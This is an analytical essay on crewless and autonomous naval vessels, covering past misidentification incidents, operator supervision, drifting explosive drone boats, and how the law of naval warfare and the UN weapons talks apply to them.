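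A hurried crew can make a fatal mistake even when its data are correct. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracks and controls missiles, recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

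The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and expectation had distorted how the crew read its data. An operator had probably also picked up a military code from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas airport. The crew was mainly at fault, though the design of the displays contributed. The large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from small figures on a console and call it out.

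The crew of another American cruiser, *Gettysburg*, had worse equipment when they mistook two US Navy F/A-18 fighters for Houthi anti-ship missiles and fired on them in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. One of the cruiser's missiles hit a jet, whose two crew ejected and survived, and a second passed just behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and the data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had both been failing on and off. The Washington Times (2025) reported that operators who had just come on shift did not know about the identification fault.

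Faulty equipment on the cruiser *Gettysburg* did not show that the jets were friendly, and nobody told the new shift about the fault. The crew then missed other evidence that the jets were friendly, and ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The cruiser had also spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was protecting. Task & Purpose reported that investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". An operator ashore who takes over a USV mid-mission could easily be unaware of a fault too, so the screen should show which sensors are faulty next to any label that depends on them.

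Some defences, such as the radar-guided gun Phalanx, can find and fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, because a missile at 600 knots covers its last 2 miles in 12 seconds. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack in the Gulf, the battleship *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of reflective fibres that produces false radar echoes. The Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett*, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit *Missouri*, 2 to 3 miles away. The Pentagon's later account records no injuries. The gun targeted the wrong object, but the procedure was also at fault because it left the gun free to fire towards a friendly ship.

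In June 1996, a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. The gun could not correct this human error because it could not distinguish the aircraft from the target.

### How well people supervise autonomous ships

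Research on civil ships shows more about what supervisors find difficult. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated vessels and found that operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in emergencies and in handovers between software and people. This finding comes partly from hazard analysis, in which researchers consider how each possible command could cause harm, so it is better evidence of where late takeovers are likely than of how often they happen.

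Some of the danger comes from confusion about the system's mode, which determines whether the operator or the software is supposed to act. Zhang and colleagues describe two supervisory roles: the operator either decides when to take over or waits for a takeover request from the system. If the operator is waiting for a request but the software wasn't designed to make one, nobody acts. During a 30-second delay, a boat at 40 knots travels more than 600 metres.

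An operator who trusts the software too much may accept a false label, and one who trusts it too little may override a safe turn. Neural networks make it harder to judge how much trust is right, because operators can't see how they reach their outputs. During the Pacific deployment of 2023, the software sometimes followed the COLREGs in ways that surprised the people watching it, which shows how operators might misjudge it at sea.

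Explanations may help. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, tested them on four experienced marine officers, each of whom supervised a simulated 8-metre boat through four encounters. The collision-avoidance program proposed a manoeuvre, which the officer could accept or decline. It used model predictive control, adding up several costs for each possible manoeuvre. To explain its choice, the interface compares the proposal with an alternative and picks the item on which the proposal has the biggest advantage:

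*advantage* = *cost of the alternative on that item* − *cost of the proposal on that item*

Suppose a starboard turn gets a penalty of 2 for collision risk and 3 for leaving the route, while slowing down gets 8 and 1. The turn has the lower total penalty, 5 against 9. Its biggest advantage is a collision penalty 6 points lower, so the explanation compares how closely the boat would pass the other ship in each case.

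The officers' responses suggested that such explanations helped them understand the program's goal. The explanations were most valuable in encounters with several vessels, but they could also add to the officers' workload. Jose and colleagues therefore suggest showing them on request or only in certain situations. That seems sensible, though four people are too few to measure whether explanations improve decisions.

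The method is also biased, because it picks only from the items on which the proposal does better. In the example, it would leave out that slowing down keeps the boat closer to its route. The study assumed that the program had exact positions for all other vessels. At sea, a program that failed to detect a fishing boat could give a clear and convincing explanation for turning towards it. An operator approving an attack would have the same problem, with less time to decide and an enemy trying to deceive the sensors.

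Alternatively, software could request human help whenever the risk of attacking the wrong target is too high. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) object that judging this risk may be no easier than identifying the target. The satellite radar tests support this objection, since the software sometimes reported higher confidence for an unfamiliar type of ship than for those it had been trained to recognize. Requesting help also depends on a working communications link, and a submerged vehicle could reveal its position by transmitting.

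### Live explosives without a link

A boat that loses its link or its engine still carries its explosives. If it drifts at 1 knot, it covers 24 nautical miles a day and can reach a shipping lane or a beach long after its mission has failed. *US-made naval drone with active warhead washes up in northern Turkey* (Yaylali, 2026) counted five out-of-control naval boats on Turkish shores between September 2025 and March 2026. The earlier four were Ukrainian boats of the Magura family. Fishermen found one off Trabzon, packed with explosives, according to TWZ's *Explosive-Packed Ukrainian Drone Boat Found 900 Miles Away In Turkey* (2025).

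The fifth was an AEGIR-W, a boat from the American company Sierra Nevada that can carry 300 kilograms. It came ashore near Ünye on 20 March 2026. Turkish specialists found that it was still operational and carried a warhead, so they towed it 4 kilometres out to sea and blew it up. Turkey's defence ministry believed that the boat's engine had failed (Daily Sabah, 2026). If the boat had a self-destruct or shutdown device, the device had not made it safe.

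Romanian divers dealt with a similar danger in December 2025. They found a Sea Baby-type boat drifting 36 nautical miles east of Constanța and destroyed it with a controlled explosion, according to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *A maritime drone has been neutralized in the Black Sea*. Ukraine said the boat was not its own (Romania Insider's *Sea drone detected in Romanian territorial waters not ours, Ukraine says*).

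On 7 May 2026 Greek fishermen found a Magura moving in circles in a cave on the island of Lefkada, with its engine still running (The Maritime Executive's *Greek Fisherman Find Ukrainian Drone Boat in the Ionian Sea*, 2026). Investigators suspected that a technical failure had sent it off course, while Kyiv denied that it was Ukrainian (Cyprus Mail's *Greek probe finds suspected Ukrainian sea drone lost course after malfunction*, 2026). To Vima's *What the Drone’s GPS Tells About Its Origin* reported that the explosive trigger had not been activated. That probably prevented an explosion in the cave, but nothing had shut down the engine.

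At Constanța a self-destruct device probably did work, but it went off in port. Port staff found the boat wedged at a berth at about 05:50, and disposal teams were still examining it when it exploded at about 10:30. They had already cleared the area, and nobody was hurt. Ukraine had lost control of four boats, and the Romanian government said that the other three also self-destructed (KIRO 7). A merchant ship about 78 nautical miles away reported two explosions at 10:45.

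ACLED's *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) says either a deadline or a remote trigger caused the explosion in the port. Militarnyi's *Surface Drone Explodes in Romania’s Port of Constanța* (2026) mentions reports that the disposal team had identified a pre-set timer. A timer seems more likely, because a remote trigger would have needed a working link to a boat that Ukraine said it could not control. The same kind of device that may have removed a danger far out at sea may therefore have created one beside a pier.

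Procedures also failed. The Romanian government's statement suggested that Ukraine gave no warning until Romania contacted it, and the public alert went out at about 11:20, nearly an hour after the explosion. Ernst puts Ukraine's confirmation at about 06:20, but according to Agerpres' *Ukraine states that drone incident near Constanta is isolated case* (2026), Romania's defence ministry later said that was when port authorities first alerted the navy.

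The Romanian defence minister then asked Ukraine to program its boats to self-destruct in a safe area if they drift. The request is reasonable, but a boat with a jammed or spoofed receiver may be unable to determine whether it is in one. Every automatic response to a lost link has a similar weakness.

| Response | When it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the engine | In open water, with a recovery vessel nearby | The boat drifts into traffic or ashore |
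| Go home | If the engine and navigation work | A false position sends it elsewhere |
| Disarm the explosives | Almost anywhere | An enemy recovers the boat, or a disposal team can't tell whether it is safe |
| Explode after a set time | Far from other vessels | The boat has reached a port or a shipping lane |

A combination would be safer than any of these alone. The boat could first disarm its trigger, then explode or sink after a few hours if it still had no link and could confirm that it was far from land. A delay of a few hours would outlast most satellite interference episodes in the earlier ship-tracking study, and a boat drifting at 1 knot would move only a few miles in that time. A boat that could no longer determine its position should stay disarmed, even if that let an enemy capture it.

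### Capture and hacking

An enemy can learn a lot from an intact boat. Russian forces studied the Ukrainian boat that washed up near Sevastopol on 21 September 2022 before they destroyed it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Better than Moskva* (2022). The capture did not prevent Ukraine from attacking Sevastopol with boats of the same type about five weeks later. Greek investigators took the Lefkada boat apart and examined its data to find out its mission and where it had set out from.

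The recognition software may be more valuable to an enemy than the hull. In Reifschneider's tests, adversarial patches hid a boat much more often when the attacker knew the detection program or a closely related one, and an enemy could gain that knowledge by capturing the program. A navy can encrypt the software and erase the keys when someone opens the case, which is less dangerous to bystanders than blowing up the boat.

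A hacker who gets into the boat's control system could send a false command, or record a genuine one and repeat it later. Encryption alone does not stop a repeated message, so each command also needs a number or time that the boat will accept only once. The stray command that started a towed boat's engine off California shows how much harm a single accepted command can do. After the Constanța explosion, some claimed that Russia was deliberately redirecting Ukrainian boats towards NATO countries, but The Maritime Executive called such claims unsubstantiated. No public evidence establishes that anyone has hacked an armed USV and turned it against another target.

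### Misreading another navy's vessel

A warship's crew can usually radio an approaching vessel to ask what it is doing. A USV may have nobody available to answer, especially if jamming has cut its link, so its silence is weak evidence of hostility. Sparrow and Lucas argue that governments may find foreign crewless vessels more suspicious than crewed ones. A navy may be more willing to send crewless vessels into waters where they could provoke a military response, because it risks no crew.

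It may also be hard to establish who owns a drone. According to *Russian drones sank civilian ship on NATO's doorstep, official says* (Cook, 2026), three naval drones sank the Greek-owned container ship *Contship Jet* off Bulgaria on 28 October 2026. A week later, a NATO official said that features of the electronics and a second intelligence source had identified the drones as Russian, but Bulgaria's prime minister still did not confirm that Russia was responsible. A government that had to respond within hours would have had much weaker evidence.

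Crewless vessels can also reduce the pressure to retaliate, because nobody dies when one is lost. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a strike that he said would have been disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Such restraint depends on both sides knowing that nobody was aboard. It is also unlikely if a stray explosive boat kills people in a neutral port.

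### Machines that do not tire or panic

Supporters of autonomy reply that software doesn't get tired, frightened or fixated on an expected threat. The *Vincennes* case partly supports them, because a program that compared the airliner's successive altitudes would have reported a climb, even during a gun battle. But an automated system can still fire at the wrong object, as the Phalanx that hit *Missouri* did.

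A fault in shared software can affect many ships at once, whereas a tired sailor's mistake usually affects one. After the *Gettysburg* shooting, the Navy found that a fault in how identification equipment worked with other systems was not limited to cruisers, and officials called it "across the board". The Navy can also correct such a fault throughout the fleet, and it spent more than $55 million fixing weaknesses in Aegis.

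A better argument for crewless vessels is that a navy can risk them to get a closer look. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that a USV or UUV might therefore have to take more precautions than a crewed ship before it attacks. A submerged vehicle could use active sonar or surface to check a target, even if that exposed it. They also raise the objection that losing the vehicle could endanger friendly forces who depend on its mission.

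The best evidence for this argument comes from mine hunting, where navies already send crewless vehicles to inspect objects that could kill a diver. For attacks on ships, the advantage is plausible, but nobody has published a trial that measures it. A frigate that appears 24 pixels long from 5 miles away would appear about 120 pixels long from 1 mile, which should make it much easier to recognise. At 30 knots the boat would cover those 4 miles in 8 minutes, but it would look to the frigate's crew like an explosive boat on an attack run. At 10 knots it would look less threatening, but the approach would take 24 minutes and give the frigate more time to leave or open fire.

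## What the law of the sea and of naval warfare requires

The law of naval warfare places duties on governments and commanders, such as attacking only military targets and searching for survivors afterwards, but no treaty sets a maximum error rate for an armed boat. Whether a navy can carry out these duties with a crewless vessel depends heavily on how well the software, sensors and radio links work. The vessel's legal status as a warship depends mainly on how lawyers interpret one article of a treaty, so better technology won't settle that question.

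### Warship or weapon

Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry that state's markings and be under the command of a commissioned officer. It must also be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". Only warships have belligerent rights, which include attacking the enemy, searching merchant ships and enforcing a blockade.

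Taken literally, "manned by a crew" requires people aboard. In *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Nasu and Letts (2020) accept that the wording suggests this. But they trace the definition to a 1907 treaty on converting merchant ships into warships, and find no sign that its drafters, who did not discuss crewless craft, meant to exclude them. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor of international law, goes back further in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, to the 1856 ban on privateering, the practice of licensing private ships to attack enemy trade. Because privateers often hired criminals as crew, he argues that the definition is about military discipline rather than where the crew is.

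His argument is persuasive for a boat that naval personnel steer from shore, because they are under the same discipline as sailors aboard. It is less persuasive for a boat that picks its own targets, because discipline restrains people and no person is choosing the target.

Heintschel von Heinegg helped to write the Newport Manual, a guide to the existing law of naval warfare by experts from six countries, including the United States, Japan and India (Defense One (2023)). Under the manual, any state may designate a crewless vessel as a warship. James Kraska, who co-wrote the manual, reports in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) that the second edition covers even a vessel that "operates independently of human decision-making". Such a vessel may still have a commanding officer and a crew, on another ship or ashore. That seems reasonable if the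 officer can call the vessel back, but an officer who cannot reach a UUV for two months has about as much command over it as a minelayer has over a mine it has laid.

The US Navy's legal handbook also says that neither the commander nor the crew needs to be aboard. Australia uses the broader category of "naval vessels" for its crewless craft. Ukraine calls its boats drones or weapons, and there is no public evidence that it has registered them as ships. Sea Baby might fail Article 29 even with a remote crew, because a security service, not the navy, operates it. With so little consistent practice, CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* calls the status of crewless vessels uncertain and recommends an international agreement.

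Experts revising another guide, the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), have been more sceptical. Heintschel von Heinegg recalls "considerable opposition" among them to counting certain crewless craft as warships. He is not a neutral witness, because he and some others left the group, unhappy with its slow pace and with the limits on changing the manual's rules, and wrote the Newport Manual instead. He declines to speculate about his opponents' reasons.

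A crewless craft that is not a warship could be a weapon. David Letts, another of the Newport Manual's editors, says in Lawfire's *David Letts on the “Updated Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare”* (2025) that the Manual puts the explosive boats used by Russia and Ukraine in this category. The category suits a boat that destroys itself in the attack, as a torpedo does. It suits a Sargan with a machine gun less well, because that boat can return and fight again. Nasu and Letts expect a craft to count as a torpedo if its designers intended it to be used once, but not if they intended it to be recovered.

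| Question | If the craft is a warship | If it is a torpedo or mine |
|---|---|---|
| May it cross another state's territorial sea? | Yes, if its passage is "innocent", though some states demand notice or permission | No, not without consent |
| May it attack? | Yes, in its own right | Only as a weapon that a state's forces use |
| May it stop and search merchant ships? | Yes in law, but it has nobody to send aboard | No |
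| Must it become harmless if it fails? | No specific rule | Yes |

Warship status matters less for attacks by a one-way craft that sailors launch from a beach than for attacks by a large armed vessel that patrols by itself for months. A navy may lawfully fire a missile battery on a cliff at an enemy frigate, even though the battery is not a warship, and the one-way craft is in much the same position. Nasu and Letts warn that if the large vessel counted only as an ordinary ship, a navy could use it to attack only in self-defence, or under the control of the warship that launched it.

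The classification of a USV also matters in peacetime. A coastal state that regards a passing USV as a weapon might seize it, or destroy it and claim self-defence. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea while a US government ship was recovering it. Nasu and Letts think that China had no right to keep the glider, however it was classified, because it was US government property. That protection would not give an armed boat a right to sail through another country's waters.

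### Which ships software could lawfully attack

An attacker must distinguish military objectives from everything else. A military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction or capture would bring a definite military advantage. Dahl (2026), in *International Military Manuals as Sources of Law or Guidance for Best Practice*, traces the concept partly to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and says lawyers took for granted that the concept applied more widely.

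Enemy warships are military objectives by their nature. McLaughlin, in *Some current (and enduring) challenges in the application and interpretation*, describes targeting at sea as primarily "platform-based", meaning that an attacker judges the ship rather than each person on it. This suits recognition software, which is better at identifying types of ship than at judging what people are doing. Targeting a missile boat rarely requires the kind of judgment a soldier on land may have to make about whether a man with a spade is burying a bomb or planting potatoes.

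Two navies can sail the same type of warship, as Greece and Turkey do with the German-designed MEKO 200 frigate. Software that recognised the type perfectly could still attack a neutral navy's ship, and more training in recognising that type would not prevent this.

The law on merchant ships is much harder to automate because it depends on what a ship does. An enemy merchant ship is normally a civilian object, but the San Remo Manual lists activities that can make it a military objective. The table compares some of these activities with the evidence a crewless boat might have.

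| Activity | What could establish it | How software could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sailing in convoy with enemy warships | Tracks of all the ships over several hours | A ferry happens to follow the same lane |
| Refusing an order to stop | A radio order, then a track that shows no slowing | The crew did not hear or understand the order |
| Laying mines | Camera images, perhaps sonar | Crab pots going over the stern look similar |
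| Resupplying enemy warships | Long observation, intelligence | The ship looks like any other tanker |
| Carrying military materials | Cargo records or an inspection | Nothing is visible from outside |

Convoys are probably the easiest case, since tracking software already measures whether ships hold their positions relative to each other. Refusal to stop is harder to judge than it looks, because a loaded tanker may need 15 minutes or more to stop. A program that allowed only five minutes would misclassify a tanker that was complying. Better hull recognition would barely help with the last two rows, which cover ships such as *Sparta IV* and the *Angara*.

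Neutral merchant ships have stronger protection. An attacker that suspects one of carrying contraband must normally order it to stop for a search, and may attack only if the ship clearly refuses or resists after a warning. Nasu and Letts ask how a craft with nobody aboard could inspect a cargo hold. Such a craft could usefully follow the ship and call for a crewed vessel, but people would still have to make the legal judgement.

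Some vessels, including hospital ships, lifeboats, passenger ships carrying only civilians, and small coastal fishing boats, are exempt from attack unless they abuse their protection. The San Remo Manual adds that an attacker in doubt about whether an exempt vessel is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. A program can imitate this presumption by requiring a high confidence score before it attacks, but it may still give a high score to an unfamiliar fishing boat that ought to raise doubt.

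The manual gives no numerical threshold for doubt. In the earlier example, where 32 per cent of flagged vessels were hostile, attacking every flagged vessel would be hard to defend as an honest effort to distinguish hostile vessels from others. If 96 per cent were hostile, an attack would be easier to defend, particularly if the target was about to fire. A commander has to judge this from the circumstances, and cannot do so without knowing the software's error rate in that traffic.

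### Proportionality and precautions

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule applies to attacks on lawful targets, such as an ammunition ship moored beside a ferry terminal. It doesn't excuse hitting the ferry by mistake, which is a failure to distinguish civilian vessels from military targets or to take precautions.

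Lawyers disagree about which civilians to count when judging whether an attack is proportionate. On one view, the count includes civilians near the target ship but not those aboard it, because attacks at sea are directed at ships. The San Remo Manual's definition of collateral casualties makes no exception for civilians aboard. McLaughlin concedes that differences between naval law and the wider law of war can look "archaic and obtuse".

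The choice affects what information the software would need. On the narrow view, radar and cameras could supply much of it by counting the ships within range of the blast, though they would miss some small boats. On the wider view, the software would also have to estimate who is inside the target. One cargo ship might carry 20 civilian sailors and a similar one 300 refugees, and a camera outside the hull cannot show the difference. No sensor can measure how these lives weigh against the value of sinking the ship, so that remains a matter of judgement on either view.

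A commander can make part of that judgement in advance, for example by approving attacks only on warships more than 5 miles from any other vessel. The boat then measures a distance instead of making a moral comparison. The rule is safe only if the boat detects the other vessels, and detection software performs worst on small wooden vessels.

Of an attacker's legal duties, the duty to take precautions depends most directly on how well the technology performs. An attacker must gather information about what is in the area, choose weapons that limit harm to civilians, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" at sea, which some lawyers consider less demanding than the "feasible" precautions it requires on land. The San Remo Manual calls for all feasible measures at sea as well.

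Which precautions are feasible depends on the equipment. If a second, independent sensor would prevent most false target identifications at little cost, a navy that leaves it off would struggle to argue that it did what it reasonably could. The duty to take feasible precautions may likewise come to include updating the software. Jamming makes the duty to call off an attack harder to meet, because the boat may be the only thing still able to detect that a passenger ship has arrived.

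### Surrender and people in the water

An attacker may not fire on a ship that has surrendered. Software might miss the signs of surrender. People can misread them too, but a human officer can hold fire and ask the crew whether they are surrendering.

Long-range missiles cannot respond to a surrender after launch either, and the law does not ban them for that reason. This comparison helps justify using a one-way craft that will reach its target within ten minutes. But if a vessel waits off a port for weeks, the navy using it would have to give enemy crews some way to surrender, such as a monitored radio channel. Otherwise a crew could surrender properly and still be attacked.

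The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 protects hospital ships and people who are wounded, sick or shipwrecked. Additional Protocol I extended much of this protection to civilians, as the International Committee of the Red Cross explains in *The humanity compass* (2025). After each engagement, the warring parties must take all possible measures to search for and collect survivors.

Sparrow and Lucas explain that sailors take the duty to rescue people at sea so seriously because the sea can kill any of them, and each is safer if all expect to rescue one another, including enemies. A crewed ship may decline to attempt a rescue that would endanger the people aboard, but this excuse is much weaker for a crewless vessel. However, a vessel with no means of rescue may have no duty to attempt one, so a navy could in effect avoid the duty by building its vessels without such means.

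The Geneva duty rests on the warring party and not on each boat, which partly resolves the problem because the party can send another ship or ask neutral vessels to help. The Corsair, a small USV, can pick people up, but its capacity of 1,000 pounds limits it to about five adults at a time. Rescuing a frigate's crew of 200 would take about 40 such boats. Carrying inflatable rafts and transmitting the position of survivors would be more practical, and neither needs advanced software. If a second wave of boats arrives, it will need to recognise the survivors, and swimmers and rafts are among the objects that cameras most often miss.

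Submarines raised the same difficulty a century ago. A 1936 agreement forbade them to sink most merchant ships without first bringing the passengers and crew to safety. At Admiral Karl Dönitz's trial in Nuremberg, the defence argued that aircraft had made such rescues impossible. The judges replied that a commander who could not rescue the crew could not sink the ship, and "should allow it to pass harmless before his periscope". On this reasoning, a navy could not justify breaking the rule by citing the limits of its own machines. But the tribunal weakened the precedent by not basing any of Dönitz's sentence on these breaches, partly because American submarines had fought in the same way.

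### Mines that break loose and torpedoes that miss

Japan and Russia laid so many contact mines in their war of 1904–05 that drifting ones endangered merchant ships. Governments responded in 1907 with the eighth Hague Convention, which bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed their target. The parties must also warn shipping about minefields as soon as military needs allow.

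The text covers neither magnetic mines nor crewless boats, but courts and navies have applied its principles more broadly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken customary law by laying mines off Nicaragua's ports without warning shipping. Nasu and Letts conclude that the law on mines now depends less on how a mine works than on how a navy uses it, though they are unsure whether this applies to a boat with built-in explosives.

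Sparrow and Lucas suggest that an autonomous torpedo may be no more than "a 'swimming' mine". An American submarine-launched mine already travels to its position under its own power and stays there until a ship comes near. If a UUV did the same with a larger charge, it would be hard to argue that better navigation alone exempts it from the Hague principles.

The torpedo rule fits one-way attack craft fairly well, but it applies when the weapon misses, and a boat whose engine stops halfway has not missed. A boat that can turn round and try again may not have missed either, and Nasu and Letts find it uncertain when such a craft has finished its run. The rule is meant to protect innocent ships from live explosives, and that purpose applies whether the boat overshot its target or broke down on the way.

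The rule for drifting mines covers breakdowns better. Applying its one-hour limit to explosive boats would require changing the law, or at least reading it generously, but past cases suggest it would help. Under a one-hour limit, the Ukrainian boat in Constanța would have become harmless at least three and a half hours before it actually exploded, and the boat that reached Ünye would not have arrived with a live warhead.

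Loss of control is hard to define. If it means losing the radio link, a submerged UUV would have to disarm itself an hour into nearly every dive, and an enemy could disarm any boat by jamming it for an hour. If it means leaving the approved area or exceeding the approved time, a boat could stay armed without a link, but only while its position data were reliable. The second definition suits autonomous craft better, although spoofing could defeat it, as it can defeat a geofence.

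### Whether the sea suits autonomy better than land

Most of the debate about autonomous weapons assumes fighting in cities, where fighters and civilians mix and may look alike. Some naval lawyers argue that war at sea avoids much of this difficulty because the targets are large machines, the law is mainly concerned with ships rather than individuals, and fewer civilians are nearby. They conclude that naval warfare and its law leave more room for autonomy, and that some of the usual fears carry less weight at sea.

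Sparrow and Lucas agree that the oceans have few types of terrain and that almost no legitimate commercial traffic travels under water, but they identify four kinds of case in which distinction remains "a profound challenge" for a machine. They also think that judgements of proportionality should, ethically if not legally, take account of environmental damage and the deaths of enemy sailors. Sinking a loaded tanker could ruin a coast for years, and being able to recognise the tanker does little to help a machine judge whether the attack is worth that damage.

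A machine may not need to make these judgements if an officer makes them beforehand and restricts it to attacking warships in a defined, nearly empty area. But in the ICRC's *Waging warfare at sea* (2026), the legal adviser Abby Zeith questions whether the sea is still so exceptional, pointing to combat in crowded coastal waters where operations at sea, on land and in the air converge. The recent attacks in the Black Sea and the Gulf are closer to her description than to combat in the open ocean.

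At the 2 per cent false-flag rate used earlier, the number of errors depends on how busy the water is. A boat in the open Pacific that met one harmless ship a day would wrongly flag one about every seven weeks. Software watching the 138 daily passages through the Strait of Hormuz would wrongly flag two or three ships a day. The claim that the sea suits autonomy is therefore convincing for deep water far from shipping lanes, but not for a strait. It is particularly convincing for hunting submarines in deep water, though attacking a neutral submarine by mistake would be disastrous.

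It also covers only targets at sea. When the Corsairs hit the maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas, they attacked an object on land, so the stricter rules for land targets governed what their planners had to check. Naval law is accommodating partly because it requires fewer precautions, which makes an attack easier to justify in court but does not reduce the risk of hitting the wrong ship.

### Reviewing a weapon before use

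Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that this is one of the few rules of the law of war that also apply in peacetime. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. An armed USV should still need a review even if it is classed as a warship, because its gun and the software that selects targets for it are themselves means of warfare.

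A weapon is unlawful by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military target. Few USVs would fail that test everywhere, so reviewers are more likely to find that a boat is lawful in some settings and not in others. They need more than an average accuracy because accuracy can vary widely between settings, as it did for the software whose flags were 98 per cent correct among many hostile vessels and 32 per cent correct among few. An approval would therefore need to state the waters, density of traffic, weather and types of target for which the test results hold.

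The evidence for such an approval can be gathered. In the earlier example, the software had to flag no more than one harmless vessel in 940 for 90 per cent of its flags to be correct. By the rule of three, observing about 2,800 harmless ships without a false flag would show with 95 per cent confidence that the software met that limit. An unarmed boat could observe that many passages in the Strait of Hormuz in about three weeks of normal traffic. Repeat passages by ferries and other regular visitors would add less evidence, and the result would apply only to that strait, that season and that version of the software.

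Software updates strain the legal review process most. A review that took months made sense when a torpedo stayed the same for 20 years. If a navy can retrain a recognition model in six days, its lawyers must either review a stream of new versions or agree in advance which changes are too small to need a new review. A sensible minimum would be to test each update automatically on a fixed set of ship recordings, including every type exempt from attack, before it is installed on an armed boat.

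### Who answers for a mistake

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they use software to do it. If a navy's boat sinks a neutral ferry, the injured state can claim compensation from the government without identifying the faulty code. It may still have to show that the navy fell below the required standard of care, which remains poorly defined for AI. Governments also settle such claims without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air flight 655.

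Punishing an individual is much harder, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness. An operator who approves a false label in good faith has probably committed no crime, and neither has a programmer whose tests missed a rare type of fishing boat. A commander may have committed one by sending a boat into a busy strait after reading that most of its target identifications are false. Measured error rates are therefore evidence of what the commander knew, as well as a means of improving the software.

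Critics call the remaining cases an accountability gap. The gap is real, but crewed ships have one too. For example, nobody went to prison after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Autonomy adds the risk that nobody can reconstruct the decision to attack. A one-way craft destroys its records, so unless it transmits them first, investigators may be unable to tell whether it hit a ferry because of an operator's choice, a faulty sensor or a deliberate setting.

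A mistaken attack on another navy's ship could lead to more than a claim for damages, because international law allows a state to use force in self-defence after an armed attack. Lawyers have not settled whether an unintended attack counts as one. International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026) includes separate articles on intention and on the threshold for an armed attack. A government that has just lost a warship is unlikely to wait for legal agreement before responding.

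### The San Remo revision and the UN talks

Work on a new San Remo Manual began in 2019. The 1994 manual has shaped many navies' handbooks, but parts of it are unclear or contradict each other, according to the University of Adelaide's *Update to the San Remo Manual*. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL), which oversees the project, says the Covid-19 pandemic badly disrupted the work. In September 2025 the institute hosted 52 participants for what it called the first expert meeting of the update (IIHL), although Heintschel von Heinegg describes several earlier sessions.

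The United Kingdom told the United Nations in 2026 that the September meeting had worked through an initial set of rules, and that the next meeting was due in Singapore later that year. No revised rule on crewless vessels has been published. Even a finished manual would not bind governments, because it would be a restatement of the law by experts rather than an agreement between states.

The UN talks could produce binding rules, but they have been slow. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has drafted a possible agreement, and the group's *Rolling text* (2025) contains the draft as of December 2025. The whole draft is provisional until the group agrees on everything in it.

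The draft covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. It also covers weapons used only to damage objects. A USV approved in advance to attack a class of frigate would clearly be covered. Some influence mines might be too, though the draft leaves room to exclude certain types of system.

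The draft would prohibit using such a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law of war requires. Under the draft, users should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A weapon should not be able to change its own mission significantly through learning while in use. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys or disarms it. This last measure would apply to drifting boats that the Hague rules may not cover, but the draft uses the word "should" and sets no time limit.

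The draft also states that people and governments cannot transfer responsibility to machines, and calls for reviews of significant changes to targeting functions. Like existing law, it sets no maximum error rate. Its central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", can be read in very different ways. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said at the group's September 2026 session that such references create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control.

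UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement in 2026. In March the chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, said the talks would realistically miss this deadline and warned that some countries might pursue a separate treaty elsewhere (Le Poidevin). The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

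The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result diluted. Campaigners count 98 states that support a binding text or are open to negotiating one. Those states could agree on a treaty outside the convention, where they would not need consensus, but it would not bind the American or Russian navy unless those governments joined.
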